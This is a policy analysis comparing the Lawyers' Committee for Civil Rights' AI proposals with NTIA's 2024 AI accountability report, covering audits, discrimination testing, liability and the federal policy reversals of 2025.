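In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Trump issued an executive order on 11 December, nine days after Clarke reintroduced her bill. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, gave the Commerce Department until March 2026 to identify the most burdensome ones, and asked for draft legislation to override them. The order also made NTIA responsible for withholding some broadband money from states with such laws.

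The group's 2023 model legislation has no section on whether it would override state law. The omission is notable because the group adapted the model from a 2022 privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws. Unlike that bill, the AI Civil Rights Act would leave duties under state law in place, so states could demand more than the federal minimum.

An override could allow a deal in which companies accept strong federal rules in return for a single national standard. Clarke's bill as written offers them the rules without the single standard, so they have little reason to support it. The administration also objects to the substance of such rules. In his order, Trump criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A national ban on disparate impact would invite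 the same complaint even if it replaced every state law.

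## How did NTIA's March 2024 report treat these points?

NTIA agreed with the Lawyers' Committee that voluntary promises were not enough for high-risk AI systems. In its report of 27 March 2024, it recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of some of these systems. The report was much vaguer about discrimination and about who should be able to sue, and it did not ask Congress for a civil rights law on AI. The comparison below uses the positions the Lawyers' Committee had taken publicly by June 2023.

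### From information to consequences

Goodman, the report's principal author, describes accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information about a system, such as documents on its training data. The second is evaluation, which includes audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The third is consequences, which may come from a regulator, a court or customers who go elsewhere.

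For example, a company that sells hiring software records which past applicants' data it used to train the software. An auditor uses those records to work out why the software rejects more women, and a regulator or a rejected applicant then uses the audit against the company. Without that last step, the company can ignore the audit, as New York's hiring law allows.

Most of the report is about the first two links, which NTIA called "accountability inputs". The Lawyers' Committee had put more emphasis on the third link by demanding strong enforcement.

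NTIA made eight recommendations. Three were for guidance on audits, disclosure and liability, and two were for government spending on people, tools and research. The other three were regulatory. According to Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a law firm's summary, they concerned independent evaluations, the government's capacity to oversee AI across sectors, and federal contracting.

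| Request | NTIA's words | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits | Agencies should "require as needed independent evaluations" of high-risk systems | Adopted but softened |
| Impact assessments | Self-assessments are "unlikely to be sufficient" | Left open |
| Testing for discrimination | Depends on "the relevant law and norms" in each field | Left open |
| Enforcement and liability | Liability is "largely beyond the scope of this Report" | Left open; a new right to sue passed over |
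| New legislation | Calls for "comprehensive federal privacy legislation" | Privacy law adopted; AI civil rights law passed over |

### Mandatory audits

NTIA went further on audits than the 2022 privacy bill the Lawyers' Committee had endorsed, which let companies assess themselves. NTIA also wanted some systems evaluated before and after release, as the Lawyers' Committee had asked financial regulators to require of banks.

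But the words "as needed" leave the decision to each agency. NTIA added that high-risk systems should face mandatory evaluation "in some circumstances", and that requiring audits of all of them might not yet be feasible because the audit industry was immature. Part of its answer was to impose requirements anyway, because it expected them to make the industry mature faster. That is plausible, because few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that the first requirements for audits of American public companies followed from the 1929 stock market crash. Still, an agency that preferred to wait could cite NTIA's doubts about feasibility.

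Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was blunter with reporters, saying "the government ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems," according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). His examples were systems that directly affect physical safety or health, which would exclude tenant-screening scores. The written recommendation could include them because it covers risks to "rights or safety". Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reports that Davidson said high risk would look different in each sector.

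NTIA didn't draw up its own list of high-risk systems but called a draft list from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a promising approach. OMB's final version, issued the day after NTIA's report, presumed that AI used for hiring, lending and tenant screening affects people's rights. But it applied only to the government's own use of AI, so it didn't cover a private landlord's software.

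One of NTIA's less prominent suggestions was to create national registries of high-risk AI systems in use and of audits that companies can disclose. These might have helped a great deal with enforcement. If registration had been compulsory, New York's inspectors could have compared the employers that reported using a tool with those that had posted an audit, though they would still have missed any employer that denied using one.

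### Impact assessments

NTIA saw a company's assessment of its own system as a starting point for an independent audit. It wanted both because a company's staff know the system and have access to its data but may judge it more kindly than an outsider would.

None of the report's eight recommendations would require a company to write an impact assessment, however. Agencies could demand one as part of the "documentation" that NTIA thought they might need to require. This is odd because NTIA recommended compulsory outside audits, which are more demanding, but left open whether to make self-assessments compulsory, a requirement that the Lawyers' Committee had supported since 2019 and that part of the software industry was willing to accept.

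### Testing for discrimination

NTIA named unlawful discrimination among the risks of AI and listed civil rights among the topics commenters wanted evaluations to cover. Its own list of what an audit should contain covers whether the company's claims are true, whether the company has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", the quality of its data, its internal controls and its communication with the public. The list does not include a separate test for discrimination.

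An auditor could look for racial gaps under the heading of risk. The trouble is that NTIA also described a narrower audit that only checks a company's claims, and such an audit can miss discrimination completely. Suppose a company says its tenant score correctly predicts who will pay the rent 90% of the time. An auditor tests it on 800 white and 200 Black renters:

- The score is right about 740 of the white renters (92.5%).
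- It is right about 160 of the Black renters (80%).
- Overall it is right about 900 of the 1,000 renters, which is exactly 90%.

The claim is true, but the score is wrong about Black renters more than two and a half times as often. NTIA seems to have seen the problem. It wrote in its final recommendations that an audit should apply substantive criteria whatever the company claims, though it didn't make racial disparity one of them.

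NTIA wrote that "What counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question" and that the answer would have to come from the law and norms of housing, employment or finance. The Center for Democracy & Technology had pointed out that anyone who writes a standard for a bias audit may have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. NTIA's position is reasonable because engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to make that decision, and civil rights law already has its own tests. But it also meant that an audit's treatment of discrimination would depend on how the government of the day interpreted those laws.

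Many companies lack the data to test their systems for discrimination, so NTIA recommended that the government supply computing power and datasets for testing "equity." One precedent is the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which has tested companies' facial recognition software since 2002 and has found differences in accuracy by race and gender. Its tests show that a federal agency can measure such gaps across many products at once, although they don't oblige any company to fix them.

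NTIA also wanted more outsiders to help write technical standards, and found that cost was one obstacle. Buying the international and engineering standards that commenters had cited would have cost more than $1,700, which would be a nuisance for a tenants' association, though trivial for Google.

### Enforcement and liability

NTIA said that AI needs consequences as well as inspections, but it did not specify most of those consequences. It discussed regulators "without commenting on the precise structure of enforcement". It listed questions about liability, such as whether a developer should pay for harm when it was not at fault and whether an auditor should be liable for a faulty audit. It recommended that the government bring together legal experts and affected communities to discuss these questions.

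The recommendations do not include a new private right of action, a serious omission from the Lawyers' Committee's point of view. NTIA recognised that people harmed by AI discrimination may not know that an AI system was involved, and said that better disclosure and audits could help them find out and bring a case under existing law. Twenty-three state and territorial attorneys general had made a similar argument.

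NTIA also suggested that certification of an AI system could become the basis for a "safe harbor", meaning protection from liability, if legislators created one. For example, a landlord with a certified screening tool might then have a defence against claims from applicants whom the tool had wrongly rejected. Civil rights groups would probably oppose such protection, and Senator Dick Durbin had warned NTIA against exempting AI companies from liability for harm. NTIA took no firm position, but said that affected people should have a say in any safe harbor.

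### New legislation

NTIA wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law, and more than 90% of the organisations that commented had stressed privacy and data protection. The Lawyers' Committee also wanted such a law, but with a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data. NTIA didn't mention this ban in its recommendation.

Salesforce, a large software company, told NTIA in a passage that Goodman quotes that a federal privacy law should prohibit using personal data to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics. NTIA could therefore have endorsed the idea without appearing to side with advocates against industry.

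NTIA wrote that agencies should use "existing and/or new authorities" for audits. Some agencies could act at once, and others would need Congress to give them the power, but NTIA did not say which. It also proposed no bill, whereas the Lawyers' Committee had published a complete statute three months earlier.

### The objections NTIA weighed

The HR Policy Association, which represents the heads of human resources at large employers, opposed requiring audits of hiring tools at that point. It argued that there were no mature, accepted standards for judging bias and fairness, and that audits could be burdensome and expose trade secrets. TechNet, a technology trade group, also thought a mandate was premature.

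The point about standards is right for many AI systems but weaker for hiring. Employers have compared selection rates under the four-fifths rule since 1978, and New York's law requires similar calculations. That method has flaws, but they are a reason to require better statistics. NTIA said that auditors who work before standards exist should disclose their methods so that others can check them.

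BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, proposed requiring both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to write impact assessments instead of undergoing independent audits. It also warned that forcing companies to publish their assessments would make them less thorough. The 2022 privacy bill dealt with this sensibly by leaving publication to the company. On this point BSA was closer to the Lawyers' Committee than one might expect, although the two disagreed about much else, including how far companies should be able to assess themselves.

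The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology arm objected to the cost of an audit, which it put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars." The Certification Working Group replied in its comment that audits cost little compared with developing a system. Protofect, another commenter, said that costs vary widely and that the government could require simpler audits in simpler cases. NTIA accepted that costs could be a burden, especially for small businesses, but thought they were manageable. It suggested shared audit standards, help with compliance, and technical tools that let auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all of a company's data.

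Customers can share much of that cost. If a developer spends $300,000 on an audit and sells its tool to 200 landlords, the audit costs $1,500 per customer. The Chamber's objection is therefore fairly weak against audits of developers, though still strong against separate audits by small deployers.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers because it thought deployers make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. NTIA disagreed and considered both developers and deployers responsible, because developers know how they built a system and deployers know where and on whom they use it. The Lawyers' Committee's model bill divides duties in much the same way.

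The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC wanted tougher rules. They argued that a system based mainly on audits can strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones, and that companies should have to prove their products are not harmful before selling them. NTIA quoted them with approval and agreed that companies should bear the burden of proving their claims. But it did not recommend licensing all AI systems, which it considered impractical, and it worried that compulsory licences could protect established companies from new competitors.

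### Did the Lawyers' Committee influence the report?

None of the report's 400 footnotes appears to cite the Lawyers' Committee's comment. The report does cite the Leadership Conference, a separate coalition, on wider participation in developing standards.

The absence of a citation doesn't prove that NTIA ignored the comment, because many of the footnotes give only examples of who held a view. NTIA's agreement with the group on some points isn't evidence of influence either. Other groups that NTIA cited, such as the AFL-CIO, had also argued against relying on voluntary measures, so NTIA might well have reached the same conclusions without the Lawyers' Committee's comment.

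### What happened after January 2025

NTIA (2024) called its recommendations "landmark" in a fact sheet. It also described them as a natural sequel to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than ten months after NTIA's report came out. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

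The revocation had no legal effect on NTIA's report, which was never binding, but it removed much of the federal work that NTIA had expected to build on.

Some of NTIA's less controversial ideas survived. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that NTIA wanted Congress to fund, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more investment in evaluating AI systems. In April 2025, OMB replaced its rules on the government's own use of AI but still told agencies to test high-impact systems before use, write impact assessments and monitor the results. It dropped its specific instructions on finding and reducing algorithmic discrimination. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks, on which NTIA had relied heavily.

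NTIA recommended that the government use its purchasing power to make suppliers adopt sound AI practices, but federal contracting policy later moved in the opposite direction. On 21 January 2025, Trump revoked a 1965 executive order that had barred most federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. Contractors still have to obey Title VII, but the Labor Department lost its main tool for checking their hiring for racial gaps, including gaps caused by software.

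The retreat on disparate impact mattered most for the Lawyers' Committee. In his order of 23 April 2025, Trump set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Several agencies then acted:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, decided to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. It had already taken down its guidance on AI hiring tools, which Goodman cites.
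- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination.
- The Justice Department in December 2025 repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

All three agencies had signed the April 2023 joint statement on automated systems.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so a worker can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, at her own expense and without the EEOC's investigators. The Justice Department's change leaves a bigger gap because only the government can enforce the disparate impact regulations for recipients of federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under them.

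These changes expose the main weakness in NTIA's treatment of discrimination, which was that it based what an audit should look for on the law and norms of each field. If its recommendations had been in force in 2025, an agency could have kept the audits but told auditors to check only for intentional discrimination, which comparing pass rates can't establish. A statute that defined disparate impact and let individuals sue would have been much harder for a new administration to undo.

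NTIA's role has also changed, because Trump's December 2025 order gave it a part in discouraging state AI laws. Congress has not passed the comprehensive privacy law that NTIA asked for, or any general requirement for independent audits of high-risk AI.
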